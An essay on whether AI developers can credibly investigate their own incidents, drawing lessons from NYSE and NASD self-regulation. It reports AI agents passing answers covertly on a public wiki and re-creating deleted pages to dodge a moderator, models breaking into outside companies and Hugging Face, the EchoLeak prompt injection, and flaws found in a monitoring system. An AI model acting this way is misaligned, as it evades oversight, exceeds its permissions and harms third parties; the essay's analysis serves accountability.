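# Can AI developers credibly investigate their own incidents?

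## Why outsiders find a developer's own findings hard to check

An AI incident is an event in which an AI model acts against its developer's intentions, or in which a person uses a model to do harm. The developer, the company that trains and runs the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, usually investigates the incident because most of the evidence is on its own computers. It also chooses which questions to ask and how much of the answer to publish. This is a self-investigation, an inquiry run by the organisation whose own conduct is in question, and people outside the company have few ways to check its findings.

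Stock exchanges and brokers' associations in the United States have long policed their own industry, and the federal government has stepped in several times when they did it badly. AI developers now face similar doubts about investigating their own incidents, which in 2026 included break-ins by AI models at outside companies.

### Incidents and private records

In one of the plainer cases of misbehaviour, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves, with tools such as a web browser) started posting in May 2026 on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by the agents. The agents seem to have been working on web-research tasks with a time limit,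 and they used the wiki to pass each other answers. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, reports that about 13,000 of the edits came in a single week in June, and that when a moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, the agents made backup copies under names beginning with ZZZ.

Misuse starts with a person, such as a fraudster who asks a model for spear-phishing emails (messages written to deceive a particular target) and gets them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists this tendency to comply with malicious requests among the known weaknesses of agents.

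The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident more narrowly, as an event that directly or indirectly causes actual harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly have led to such harm a "hazard". It is debatable which category 17,000 posts on a dormant wiki would fall into. The wider definition is more useful for judging a developer's candour, because a developer that is allowed to leave out every event without proven harm will seldom have much to report.

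Most of the evidence an investigator would want is in private records, which only the developer holds. The most important record is the transcript, the stored record of one model run. It contains the model's actions and often its chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it acts or answers. Ezell and colleagues add the developer's standing instructions to the model, the logs of changes between versions, the code that connects the model to its tools, and details of what those tools did. METR, a non-profit research group that evaluates AI models, thinks investigators should also be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

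Public incident databases contain almost no logs or reasoning traces, because their editors work from news articles and voluntary submissions. Ezell and colleagues illustrate the problem with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed an email with hidden instructions to make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public advisories describe the attack but don't establish whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests, or distinguished them and complied anyway. The two faults would need different fixes, and only the logs and reasoning traces could show which one occurred.

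### Four ways to mislead without a false statement

A developer's report can mislead readers even if every sentence in it is true. The developer may have failed to detect or disclose an incident, its records may have gaps, its analysis may be mistaken, or its report may leave out important information.

Developers do not always detect their own incidents promptly. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that Anthropic's models had broken into three outside companies months before Anthropic found out by going back through its records. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI had learned of the problem in the wiki case weeks earlier, but OpenAI acknowledged it publicly only after outside researchers had rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and released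 them. OpenAI said it had considered the episode "similar to the ones we'd shared", and that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting such events. There is indeed no such standard, so OpenAI decided what to disclose by its own judgment at the time. Outsiders could reconstruct this episode because the agents happened to write on a public site that keeps its history. If the agents had written on a server inside OpenAI, outsiders would have had nothing to rebuild.

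Counts of known incidents depend partly on what developers choose to publish. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR found 18 of them in its own tests, and companies shared two anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents: 21 from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes about new models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's higher count probably reflects how much it publishes rather than how often its agents misbehave, so these figures can make a more open developer look worse. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

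A developer that investigates may find gaps in its records. Companies delete logs to save money and protect privacy. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. Some evidence disappears without anyone deleting it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that manipulated context, such as instructions an attacker has planted, may exist only before or during an agent's run. Stored transcripts can also be incomplete. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026, OpenAI let in three outside investigators. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning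 and collaboration*, report that most of the transcripts they received lacked a small amount of the agent's activity. If a developer with incomplete records said "We found no evidence of theft", that would be true of the surviving records, but readers would take it as a claim about the event itself.

The analysis can be wrong even when the records are good. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of it to AI models. The models made errors that the team did not catch for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reviewing, and the team worries that their summaries were too charitable. A developer's own staff face the same volume of text and will be tempted to take the same shortcut. Ezell and colleagues also caution that a model's chain of thought does not always match the process that produced its action. Even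 full access sometimes leaves the cause unclear. After an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering to users, OpenAI could offer only the hypothesis that several changes, each of which looked beneficial on its own, may have caused the problem in combination.

Omissions in the final report are the hardest of these failures to spot from outside. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that public information rarely lets a reader tell whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. METR, an outside group, is unusually frank about how this happens in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company could redact non-public material about itself, and could leave the project silently before approving the release of its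 information. METR flagged a redaction only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It also dropped some unflattering claims that it thought neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it concedes that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement calls. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in its account suggests that they are wrong. But an employee writing about their own employer will feel more pressure to keep good relations than an outside group does.

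Limiting an investigation's scope (the questions, dates, systems and records it may cover) can have the same effect as a redaction. OpenAI set the dates that Wijk and colleagues could investigate, which left out the message boards that its agents had been using in training since May.

### What a clean report is worth

Some invented numbers show how much these failures matter. Suppose outsiders think there is a 20% chance that something serious happened at a developer. If nothing happened, the developer publishes a clean report, one with no serious finding, 95% of the time. If something did happen, a clean report still appears 60% of the time. The chance that something serious happened, given a clean report, is then

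0.20 × 0.60 / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.12 / 0.88, or about 14%.

The report lowers outsiders' estimate only from 20% to 14%. Suppose that outside checks cut the 60% to 10%. The same calculation then gives 0.02 / 0.78, or about 3%. A clean report with the same wording would now be more informative, because a developer with something to hide, or something it missed, would rarely be able to publish it.

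Even an honest developer could issue a clean report after as many as 60% of serious incidents. Suppose that detection, record-keeping, analysis and reporting each work 80% of the time, independently of one another. All four then work together only 41% of the time (0.8⁴), so 59% of serious incidents end in a clean report. Making one of the four perfect lowers the outsiders' estimate only from 14% to about 11%. For just 10% of serious incidents to end in a clean report, each of the four would have to work a little over 97% of the time. An outside investigator who checks the analysis but trusts the records therefore adds less than one might expect.

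An admission against the developer's interest is stronger evidence than a clean report, because a company gains from a clean report whether or not it is accurate and has little reason to invent a serious incident. In the same invented example, every report that is not clean admits a serious incident. Developers with a real incident admit it 40% of the time, and those without one raise a false alarm 5% of the time. An admission then raises outsiders' estimate of the chance of a real incident from 20% to about 67%.

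A developer should get credit only for what it admits, since admitting one break-in gives no assurance that there wasn't a second. Timing also matters. OpenAI acknowledged the wiki episode the day after outsiders had published the evidence, so they learned little from the acknowledgement except that OpenAI had known. Anthropic's disclosure of its three break-ins deserves more weight because, according to Freedman and Hadfield, nobody had detected them when they happened. Freedman and Hadfield also note that most press coverage focused on the capabilities the incidents revealed, which suggests that such an admission may harm an AI company less than it would harm, say, a bank.

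Competition can't be relied on to force the truth out. In theory, sellers with good news publish it, buyers assume the worst of those who stay silent, and soon everyone publishes, a process economists call unraveling. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) reviews why unraveling is often incomplete in practice: sellers disclose selectively, delay or bury bad news, or make their disclosures too complex to follow easily. AI incidents add a further difficulty, because a developer may have legitimate reasons for staying silent.

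### The case for self-investigation

Developers have the full documentation for their own systems and can match a user's complaint to the exact log. Even Freedman and Hadfield, who want Congress to license outside verifiers, accept that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies. Developers can also start investigating immediately. If an agent is loose on someone else's servers, the people who can switch it off need answers within hours, but METR acknowledges that a full outside investigation could take weeks or months.

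Records can also be hard to share because of what they contain. Transcripts include whatever users typed, some of it personal. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, favour giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's, but warn that evaluators on the premises are likely to come across trade secrets, sometimes by accident, may uncover improprieties that expose the company to legal trouble, and take up staff time. A precise account of how a model escaped its test environment could also help the next attacker. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", but agree that many of the details are legitimately confidential.

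Speed is the strongest of these arguments, but it supports letting the developer investigate first, not alone. Privacy and secrecy affect who may see the records and on what terms. As Brundage and colleagues note, companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, prospective buyers and hired security testers. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar precautions for AI, such as supervising the evaluators, limiting what they can take away and making them wait before they join a competitor. The worry about improprieties supports outside scrutiny, since it is what makes outsiders suspicious. Inside expertise also does not guarantee that insiders find everything. In March 2026 a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

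### Why compare AI with securities

The US Congress weighed much the same considerations when it decided how to police the securities trade, and it chose the self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private industry body that regulates its own members, usually under a public agency. Here the agency is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). All broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, must belong to an SRO, which sets standards, examines the firms and punishes those that break the rules. The SEC's *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation* (2004) calls the conflict of interest "inherent", because the same organisation serves its members' commercial interests and regulates them.

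Congress knew this and still chose self-regulation for the securities industry. Direct federal supervision of the industry's inner workings looked too expensive, and trading practices were complicated enough to require expert knowledge. Congress also thought that industry members could often act faster than a remote government agency. A developer defending self-investigation today would also cite expertise and speed. The securities record is useful because it shows how those advantages fared against the conflict of interest over several decades, with a public agency able to investigate and report on the failures.

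A developer's investigation of its own model is harder to trust than a self-regulatory organization's (SRO's) investigation of a member, for two reasons. An exchange investigating a broker has at least some distance from that broker, even if brokers run the exchange, while a developer investigating its own model is judging itself. A suspicious trade also usually leaves records with both the buyer's broker and the seller's, whereas a transcript may exist only in the developer's storage. A closer comparison is an SRO accounting for its own failures, as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the present SRO for American brokers, did when it reviewed itself after the Madoff and Stanford frauds.

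## The New York Stock Exchange: self-rule and federal supervision, 1792 to 2005

For its first 142 years, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) policed its members with hardly any public supervision. State laws applied only loosely, and members who broke the exchange's rules answered only to other members. The SEC's 2004 release on self-regulation recounts this history. The founders, a group of New York brokers, signed the Buttonwood Agreement in 1792 and promised to give one another preference when they bought and sold. Trading customs slowly became formal rules, and the exchange adopted a constitution in 1817 and detailed by-laws in 1820. It also wrote rules on its members' finances and on what companies had to report to get a listing, the right to have their shares traded there.

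Federal supervision began in 1934 and grew in stages over the next seventy years. Each stage followed evidence that the NYSE or a similar exchange had missed misconduct or treated it too leniently.

### The 1934 Act and the shotgun behind the door

The stock market crash of 1929 raised suspicions about the exchange. The Pecora hearings, a Senate inquiry named after its counsel, Ferdinand Pecora, then showed that the exchange had failed to investigate market manipulation properly. Traflet, in *Lessons in Crisis Mismanagement from the 1929 Crash*, argues that the exchange's president, Richard Whitney, and his allies answered the charges so ineptly that they made the exchange look even more dysfunctional.

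Congress responded with the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which required every existing exchange to register with the SEC and act as an SRO. The exchanges kept their own rulebooks, auditors and disciplinary committees. The SEC gained the power to investigate, require sworn statements and publish what it found. It could also change exchange rules on certain subjects, such as safeguards for members' financial soundness, but only after the exchange had failed to act on an SEC request.

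Early drafts of the law had proposed banning firms from working both as brokers, who trade for customers, and as dealers, who trade for themselves. The final version left that decision to the SEC, which moved cautiously but could always threaten a ban.

William O. Douglas, the SEC's chairman in the late 1930s, gave the best-known description of this arrangement. In May 1938 he told a dinner of stock exchange firms, as he had told a congressional committee the previous winter, that the exchanges should take the lead in policing their members. The government, he said, should keep a shotgun behind the door, "loaded, well oiled, cleaned, ready for use", in the hope of never using it. He wanted the SEC to be a public backstop, a government body that can investigate or punish when the private one does not.

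Douglas had practical reasons. To prove manipulation, his staff had to collect facts from hundreds of brokerage offices, which found the staff a nuisance, and then give the accused a full hearing. He thought a well-policed exchange could spare the SEC most of that work. But a threat like this is useful only if the government learns of a problem in time, and two months before the dinner, Douglas had found that such news could reach him very late.

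### What insiders knew about Richard Whitney

Richard Whitney, the exchange's former president, still ran a brokerage firm there. TIME (1938) reported that the firm had at one time handled about 30% of the bond orders of J. P. Morgan & Co., the bank where his brother George was a partner. The SEC's *Report on Investigation* (1938) dates Whitney's first known misuse of a customer's securities to 1926 and describes such thefts as his regular practice from 1930. His firm was insolvent for at least three and a half years before it collapsed in March 1938, and the exchange took no disciplinary action against him until that month.

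George Lutes, a clerk who earned $43 a week, set events in motion. He worked for the trustees of the exchange's Gratuity Fund, which paid benefits to the families of dead members, and he knew that Whitney had kept bonds belonging to the fund for too long. Lutes told Whitney several times that he was ready to collect them, but Whitney put him off each time. Eight months passed before Lutes told the trustees. The Wairarapa Times-Age's *Whitney Affair* (1938), a news-agency report on the SEC's hearings, quotes his explanation: "I was afraid of Whitney."

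In November 1937 the fund demanded its property back. Whitney did not have it, and he admitted to his brother George that he had been using customers' securities. According to TIME, George then borrowed $1,082,000 from Thomas Lamont, another Morgan partner, and told him that Richard was "in a jam". Richard repaid the fund two days late and stayed in business.

Several prominent men now had reason to suspect Richard Whitney. George Whitney and Lamont told nobody in authority at the exchange. Blair Williams, one of its governors, later admitted that the two-day delay had made him uneasy. Edward Simmons, another governor, knew that Richard Whitney had used the fund's cash. According to TIME, Simmons explained that he had not thought it worth mentioning because brokers generally used their customers' cash. The SEC found this remarkable, but its own report later supported him about the custom,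 describing it as usual for brokers to mix customers' money with the firm's and spend it on whatever the day's business required. A theft could therefore look like ordinary business to people who preferred not to ask.

The silence of Whitney's brother and Lamont cost other people money. Between November 1937 and March 1938, Whitney borrowed $27,361,500 from banks, brokers, friends and relatives, and he still owed $3,279,500 of it when he failed. The lenders did not have the information that the two men had.

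The SEC blamed an "unwritten code of silence" about members' misconduct. TIME's *Code of Silence* printed the SEC's conclusions alongside a reply from J. P. Morgan & Co., which called the criticism of its partners unjust. The bank argued that nobody could have concealed the matter from the exchange, because the exchange's own vice-president, who chaired the Gratuity Fund, had demanded the property and received it. This is a fair defence of Lamont up to a point, but it damages the exchange, because it means that one of its senior officers had strong grounds for suspicion more than three months before the exchange brought charges.

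The exchange eventually caught Whitney through a routine check that applied to every firm, which exposed what his friends had kept to themselves. The exchange had long required financial statements from firms that dealt with the public, and late in 1937 it extended the rule to firms like his, whose customers were brokers and banks. TIME's *Ex-Knight* relates that Whitney asked for more time when his first statement fell due in February, which raised the exchange's curiosity and led it to send its accountant to his office. A false rumour that the firm was dumping shares in the Greyhound bus company added to the suspicion.

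The SEC learned of the case on the evening of 7 March 1938, when two exchange officials arrived in Washington to tell Douglas. The exchange announced the firm's suspension the next morning, and SEC staff were examining its books within the hour. Whitney pleaded guilty to grand larceny and received a sentence of five to ten years in Sing Sing prison.

The SEC then held public hearings on 14 days and heard 52 witnesses, with the exchange's full cooperation. It published 937 pages of testimony and more than 100 exhibits with its findings, so readers could check the findings against the evidence, which few readers of an AI developer's incident report can do.

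### A new constitution and an old habit

Pressure to reform the exchange predated the scandal. The SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience* reports that in the mid-1930s specialists (members who ran the trading in particular stocks) and other floor traders owned half of the exchange's memberships but held two-thirds of its board seats. Brokers who served the public wanted a larger say, and from autumn 1937 Douglas pressed for changes. A committee set up under that pressure recommended a paid president, a trained staff and a board little more than half the size. Within hours of Whitney's expulsion in March 1938, the exchange adopted a new constitution along these lines. William McChesney Martin, the young broker who had drafted it, became the exchange's full-time president.

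That autumn Douglas obtained a package of new exchange rules by hinting that the SEC might force firms to separate their broking from their dealing. The exchange would require annual independent audits of firms that dealt with the public and send its own auditors on surprise visits. The limit on firms' debts would fall from 20 times their working capital to 15 times. Members would have to report every substantial loan that was not fully secured, which would have exposed much of Whitney's last-minute borrowing. Some authority over brokers' finances also moved to the government, as the SEC planned its own rules on brokers' debts, their handling of customers' securities and the records they had to keep.

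The exchange still had authority over discipline. On 1 November 1938 Douglas sent Martin the full transcript of the hearings and told him that it was up to the exchange, not the SEC, to decide whether anyone had broken its rules (Douglas 1938). The board met on 14 December with 29 members present and voted to take no action against the men who had kept silent. The only dissenter was Robert Hutchins, president of the University of Chicago, who represented the public on the board.

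Two days later Martin and another governor, Paul Shields, explained the vote to Douglas in private. According to the SEC's *Memorandum of Conference* (1938), they said that about ten governors saw no guilt and thought it would have been better if the whole affair "had been kept from the public and quietly hushed up". Most of the others thought the men had probably harmed the exchange, but that the SEC's publicity had punished them enough. The board also considered holding its own hearing, but rejected the idea because a hearing would inevitably clear people the SEC had accused.

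Douglas guessed that the board would have acted vigorously if the culprit had been himself, Shields or Martin rather than a Morgan partner, and both men agreed. Shields wanted to rewrite the rules. The governors had read one of them as covering dishonest trading but not a failure to report a colleague's insolvency. Martin replied that the wording made no difference, because the board would not have applied any rule to these people. When asked whether the exchange needed to be able to "pass the buck" to the SEC in such cases, both said it did.

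This memorandum, written by an SEC official, reports the board's debate at second hand. Martin (1939) later told Douglas that he could not accept the motives Douglas ascribed to the board and was confident each governor had reached "an independent and conscientious conclusion". The memorandum is still the better evidence, because its author was in the room and wrote it the next day, and the most damaging remarks in it are Martin's own. Those remarks also show the limits of the new constitution. The exchange had a new president, a professional staff and public representatives on its board, but it still could not discipline influential members. In a draft statement on the vote, the SEC (1938) concluded that the right balance between the exchanges and the government would not exist until the same rules applied to "the little fellow and the big shot alike".

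### The Special Study and the powers of 1975

Douglas left the meeting intending to find a way for the SEC to act when an exchange would not, though he was unsure the SEC had the legal power to do so. Congress did not settle the matter for almost four decades, and the next big scandal involved a different exchange.

The American Stock Exchange (Amex) was New York's second stock market. The SEC's *Report on Investigation* (1941), published when the Amex was still the New York Curb Exchange, devoted a section to the exchange's inadequate response to rule-breaking. Specialists dominated the Amex, and in the late 1950s a series of market manipulations there became public. In 1961 the SEC began to investigate two Amex specialists and soon widened the inquiry into a review of the securities markets as a whole, the Special Study of 1961 to 1963.

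The Special Study concluded that SROs naturally tend to protect their members, and that their regulatory work appears to falter without the "pointed stimuli" of a vigilant SEC. It recommended that floor members have less control over how exchanges regulated and governed themselves. In *Should Investment Companies Be Subject to a New Statutory Self-Regulatory Organization?* (2005), the legal scholar Seligman came to much the same view of the whole record. He wrote that self-regulation, in its major applications, had generally been effective only when the SEC was willing to threaten or use its powers. He held this view even though he sat on the board of the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the brokers' SRO that the Maloney Act of 1938 had made possible, and his article proposed a new SRO for investment funds.

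A Senate subcommittee reported in 1973 that an industry lacks enthusiasm for regulating itself and may use "a facade of industry regulation" to ward off something stricter. In 1975 Congress amended the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, more exchange rules and disciplinary decisions now needed the SEC's approval or were open to its review. The SEC also gained more power to change a self-regulatory organization's rules, write rules itself and enforce federal law directly.

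Congress still left the daily work to the exchanges. It thought self-regulation, despite its disappointments, had generally worked well and should be strengthened. The SEC therefore gained a say over SROs' decisions but still relied on them to notice misconduct.

### How the exchange missed the specialists' trades

The specialists of the NYSE tested that reliance between 1999 and 2003. Each stock had a specialist, who worked at a fixed post on the trading floor and was responsible for keeping the market in that stock fair and orderly. The specialist was usually supposed to act as a broker and match customers' buy and sell orders. When those orders did not balance, the specialist had to act as a dealer and trade with the firm's own money. Because specialists saw customers' orders as they arrived, the rules forbade them to trade for their own firms when two customers' orders could be matched.

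In a hypothetical case, one customer wants to sell 1,000 shares, another wants to buy 1,000, and the specialist is quoting $20.00 to buy and $20.05 to sell. The specialist should pair the two customers and take no part in the trade. A dishonest specialist could instead buy from the seller at $20.00, sell to the buyer at $20.05 and keep the $50 difference, a practice called interpositioning. In the related practice of trading ahead, the specialist fills one order from the firm's own account and then pairs the other customer with someone else at a worse price.

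People at all seven NYSE specialist firms did this. The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange, Inc* (2005) puts the harm to customers at more than $158 million. In 2004 the firms agreed to hand over that amount and pay a further $90 million in penalties. In April 2005 the SEC also brought proceedings against 20 former specialists, including two former chief executives of one of the firms (SEC, 2005).

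In the late 1980s the exchange introduced software to detect trading ahead, but it raised an alert only under narrow conditions. The customer's order had to have been on the specialist's screen for a minimum time, which was 90 seconds in 1999 and later 60, so trading ahead within the first minute raised no alert. The gap between the quoted buying and selling prices also had to be at least 6.25 cents. That had been the smallest price step when shares traded in sixteenths of a dollar, but the exchange kept the threshold for almost a year and a half after the step fell to one cent, and then lowered it only to five. The $50 trade in the example, with its five-cent gap, would have raised no alert before June 2002. The exchange had no dedicated software to detect interpositioning until late 2002, and its staff looked for it by hand.

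The analysts then examined only a small sample of the alerts. Until June 2002 they generally picked one day a month at random for each firm and looked at no more than three alerts, unless those revealed a problem. Some of the chosen days had no alerts, so the analysts reviewed nothing.

The exchange's own auditors had warned about these settings. In 1996 they recommended that the analysts draw on a whole week of alerts. The surveillance department agreed but took six years to make the change. In 1999 the auditors warned that the 90-second delay made it more likely that a self-interested specialist "would remain undetected". When an employee tested a narrower price gap in 2001 and 2002, alerts rose sharply, but the department made only small adjustments. The auditors could not compel anyone to fix the faults they had correctly identified.

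Even the narrow settings produced nearly 4,000 alerts from 1999 to 2002. Surveillance staff estimated that about three-quarters of the alerts they reviewed were likely violations, and they referred about 200 for investigation. In April 1999 one firm had almost 200 alerts, more than 40 of them in a single stock, and the analysts referred none. The analysts sometimes stopped reviewing a firm's alerts for a while after the exchange had disciplined that firm.

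The investigators did little with the cases that reached them. They confirmed the trades on the list and rarely looked for others. In 2001 they looked into 28 instances at one firm, which wrote back that most were "inadvertent clerical error". The investigators accepted this without interviewing the specialist or the clerk. They also did not know how the exchange's own order-handling system worked. Pairing two customers' orders took two keystrokes, while trading ahead meant leaving the default mode and entering several more commands, which made the firm's excuse hard to believe.

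In 2002 the investigators gave an even more reassuring account of a similar firm. They found seven violations there and recorded that a wider review of five other months had found no more, but that review had produced several further alerts. Anyone who relied on their conclusion would have been misled, although the evidence against it was in the exchange's own files.

The choice of rule kept the penalties low. One exchange rule generally required proof that the specialist had acted deliberately, and cases under it had to go to the Enforcement Division for formal discipline. A second rule covered the same trades without requiring proof of intent, and the surveillance department could handle breaches of it without Enforcement. Analysts almost always used the second rule. In August 2001 the exchange's examiners found that one specialist had traded ahead 94 times in one stock on one day, and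 they referred the trades under the first rule. The investigators considered only the second and took no timely action.

From 1999 to 2002 the exchange issued six warning letters and 24 fines for these practices, and sent no case to the Enforcement Division. The fines totaled about $17,500, while customers' losses through 2003 were about 9,000 times as large. Penalties were light partly because each theft was small, although specialists who repeated them thousands of times made tens of millions of dollars. The department once dropped a case because the customer had lost only $37, reasoning that nobody would knowingly break the law for so little.

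The exchange had the records it needed to investigate the specialists, including orders, trades and their keystroke commands, and it had staff whose job was to examine them. In June 1999 the SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange, Inc* (1999) had dealt with illegal trading by another group of floor members, and the exchange had undertaken to watch everyone on the floor continuously and to investigate signs of wrongdoing thoroughly. It improved some of its surveillance, but for more than three years it did not investigate signs of wrongdoing as thoroughly as it had promised.

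The exchange deserves credit for how it responded in June 2002, when it discovered that one specialist had engaged in a great deal of interpositioning. It began a study of every NYSE stock over a three-month period. By December the study had found the practice across the floor, and the exchange opened a wider investigation that, together with the SEC's, led to the settlements. The exchange's staff had asked narrower questions for years, but once they asked a broad enough one, they answered it in about six months.

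### Who governed the regulator

The exchange's governance came under attack at about the same time. Richard Grasso, its chairman and chief executive, resigned in September 2003 after an outcry over his pay package of about $140 million. The directors who approved it included executives of firms that the exchange regulated, so those firms had helped set the pay of their regulator's head.

The SEC took up the wider problem in November 2004 in its *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation*. The release identified four conflicts of interest within an SRO, each between the SRO's duty to regulate and its dependence on a group or activity.

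The conflict with members is the oldest, and it had worsened as firms merged. The NYSE had 27 specialist firms in 1999 and seven in 2002, and in 2003 one of them accounted for over 28% of the exchange's trading volume. An exchange is more hesitant to punish a firm that large than a smaller one. On the much smaller National Stock Exchange, a single member supplied about 47% of transaction fees in 2003.

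The exchange's market operations create a second conflict, because an exchange that loses trading to its rivals also loses money that pays for regulation. It may then relax its supervision or favour the traders who bring the most business. The SEC had already criticised the NASD for a similar problem in 1996, saying that it let its regulatory staff depend too closely on the Nasdaq market. Issuers, the companies whose shares an exchange lists, pay it fees and can move to a competitor, so an exchange that polices them risks losing their business. As exchanges became profit-making companies, there was also concern that shareholders might prefer higher earnings to spending more on investigators.

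An AI developer faces versions of most of these conflicts when it investigates its own model, because it sells the model, competes for customers and answers to investors.

The SEC nevertheless judged that the system had, in general, "functioned effectively" and served government, industry and investors well. It knew about the trouble on the NYSE's floor, since the seven specialist firms had already settled. It was also partly judging its own work, having supervised the exchanges for seventy years. But the SEC had a case, because self-regulation should be compared with what the government would have done in the exchanges' place. The SEC inspected mutual funds directly, without an SRO to share the load, and Seligman cites a government estimate that before 1998 it inspected each fund once every 12 to 24 years on average. Even with bad settings, a daily surveillance programme left a record of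 nearly 4,000 alerts that could be examined later.

The release asked for comments on alternatives ranging from separate regulatory subsidiaries to direct regulation by the SEC. One was a single SRO for the whole industry, which the creation of FINRA in 2007 partly realised. On the same occasion, the SEC also proposed that every SRO should have a majority of independent directors and send the SEC regular reports on examinations, investigations and enforcement (SEC, 2004).

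### The outside audits of 2005

On 12 April 2005 the SEC censured the NYSE for failing to police its specialists. The exchange settled without admitting or denying the findings. By then it had rebuilt its board. All its directors were independent of member firms and listed companies, and all except the chief executive were independent of management. A new chief regulatory officer reported to the board instead of to management. A committee of directors now controlled the budget, staffing and pay of the regulatory staff, including the internal auditors whose warnings the surveillance department had neglected.

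In addition to these changes, the exchange set aside $20 million for an outside auditor, and in return the SEC waived a fine. The auditor would examine the exchange's policing of the trading floor every two years through 2011. The exchange chose and paid the auditor, but the SEC's staff could object to the choice. The auditor had to test whether the exchange's procedures could detect and deter violations, and whether the exchange had kept its promises, including those of 1999. The auditor could inspect files, interview staff, watch trading and run its own tests.

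The SEC also blocked the usual ways of softening such a report. The auditor had to deliver its conclusions to the exchange's board and the SEC within 45 days of finishing, and neither the auditor nor the exchange could use legal privilege to withhold related documents from the SEC. The AI companies in METR's 2026 risk assessment had much more say over what was published.

In the settlement, the SEC also required the chief regulatory officer to swear every year for five years that the exchange was keeping its undertakings. The exchange had to run an 18-month trial of sound and video recording at the trading posts of at least 20 stocks. The recordings would capture conversations that no order system stored. When the internal auditors reviewed the trial, other staff were not allowed to comment on their drafts or try to influence their conclusions.

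The exchange had to print the outside auditor's conclusions in its annual report. Investors did not see the fuller account of weaknesses, which went to the exchange's board and, in confidence, to the SEC.

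## The NASD and the Nasdaq pricing convention, 1990 to 1996

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 brought the exchanges under the SEC, but many shares traded over the counter, where dealers bought and sold them directly with customers and each other, away from any exchange. A voluntary association of dealers had tried to raise standards in this market, but only a minority of firms had joined. The Maloney Act of 1938 gave legal standing to its successor, the NASD, which the industry organised in 1939 as the brokers' SRO.

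In 1971 the NASD launched Nasdaq, an electronic system that displayed dealers' prices. By the mid-1990s Nasdaq was the second-largest stock market in the United States. The NASD both owned and policed it, so evidence of misconduct on Nasdaq was bad publicity for the NASD's own product.

### A custom that cost customers money

Dealers called market makers kept trading going on Nasdaq. Each one displayed a bid, the price at which it would buy a stock, and an ask, the price at which it would sell. The gap between these prices was its dealer spread. Customers cared more about the inside spread, the gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask from any dealer.

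The SEC's 1996 report on the NASD gives an example with three market makers. The first quotes $20.00 and $20.75, the second $20.25 and $21.00, and the third $20.50 and $21.25. Each has a dealer spread of 75 cents, but the inside spread is only 25 cents, from $20.50 to $20.75. A customer who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them back would lose $250. Prices normally moved in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents, so the first dealer could lower its ask to $20.625, which would reduce the customer's loss to $125.

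By custom, market makers did not make that cut. When dealer spreads in a stock were 75 cents or more, dealers quoted it only in even eighths (quarters of a dollar), so the inside spread could not fall below 25 cents. When dealer spreads were narrower, they could use every eighth. The SEC checked this against more than 18 million quote changes. It found that before late May 1994, market makers followed the convention in more than 80% of the over 3,200 American stocks in Nasdaq's top tier. Of those priced above $10, dealers quoted about 78% almost entirely in even eighths.

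This custom persisted even though the average Nasdaq stock had eleven market makers competing for orders and some had more than fifty. A dealer gained little business by showing a better price, because firms generally filled their own customers' orders at the best displayed price, whoever displayed it, instead of passing the orders to that dealer. One dealer's better price therefore cost all its rivals money, which gave them a strong reason to discourage it.

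Traders enforced the convention mostly by telephone. They called those who narrowed a spread to say they were unprofessional or were ruining the market, and some firms refused to trade with them. Traders used the derogatory name "Chinese market" for an offending quote, and one firm received anonymous calls in which someone put on a Chinese accent and ordered chop suey. A trader testified that such calls had worked on him as a junior because he "wanted to be accepted".

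### What two academics could see from outside

William Christie of Vanderbilt University and Paul Schultz of Ohio State University found the pattern by chance in the early 1990s, according to Vanderbilt University's *Even Eighths Seemed Odd*. They examined 1991 quotes for 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks and, according to Eisenbeiss (2002), compared them with quotes for 100 stocks of similar price and market value on the New York and American exchanges. Christie and Schultz (1994) reported in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* that odd eighths were virtually absent for 70 of the 100 Nasdaq stocks, including Apple Computer and Lotus Development. When an odd-eighth quote appeared in one of these stocks, it typically lasted less than two minutes.

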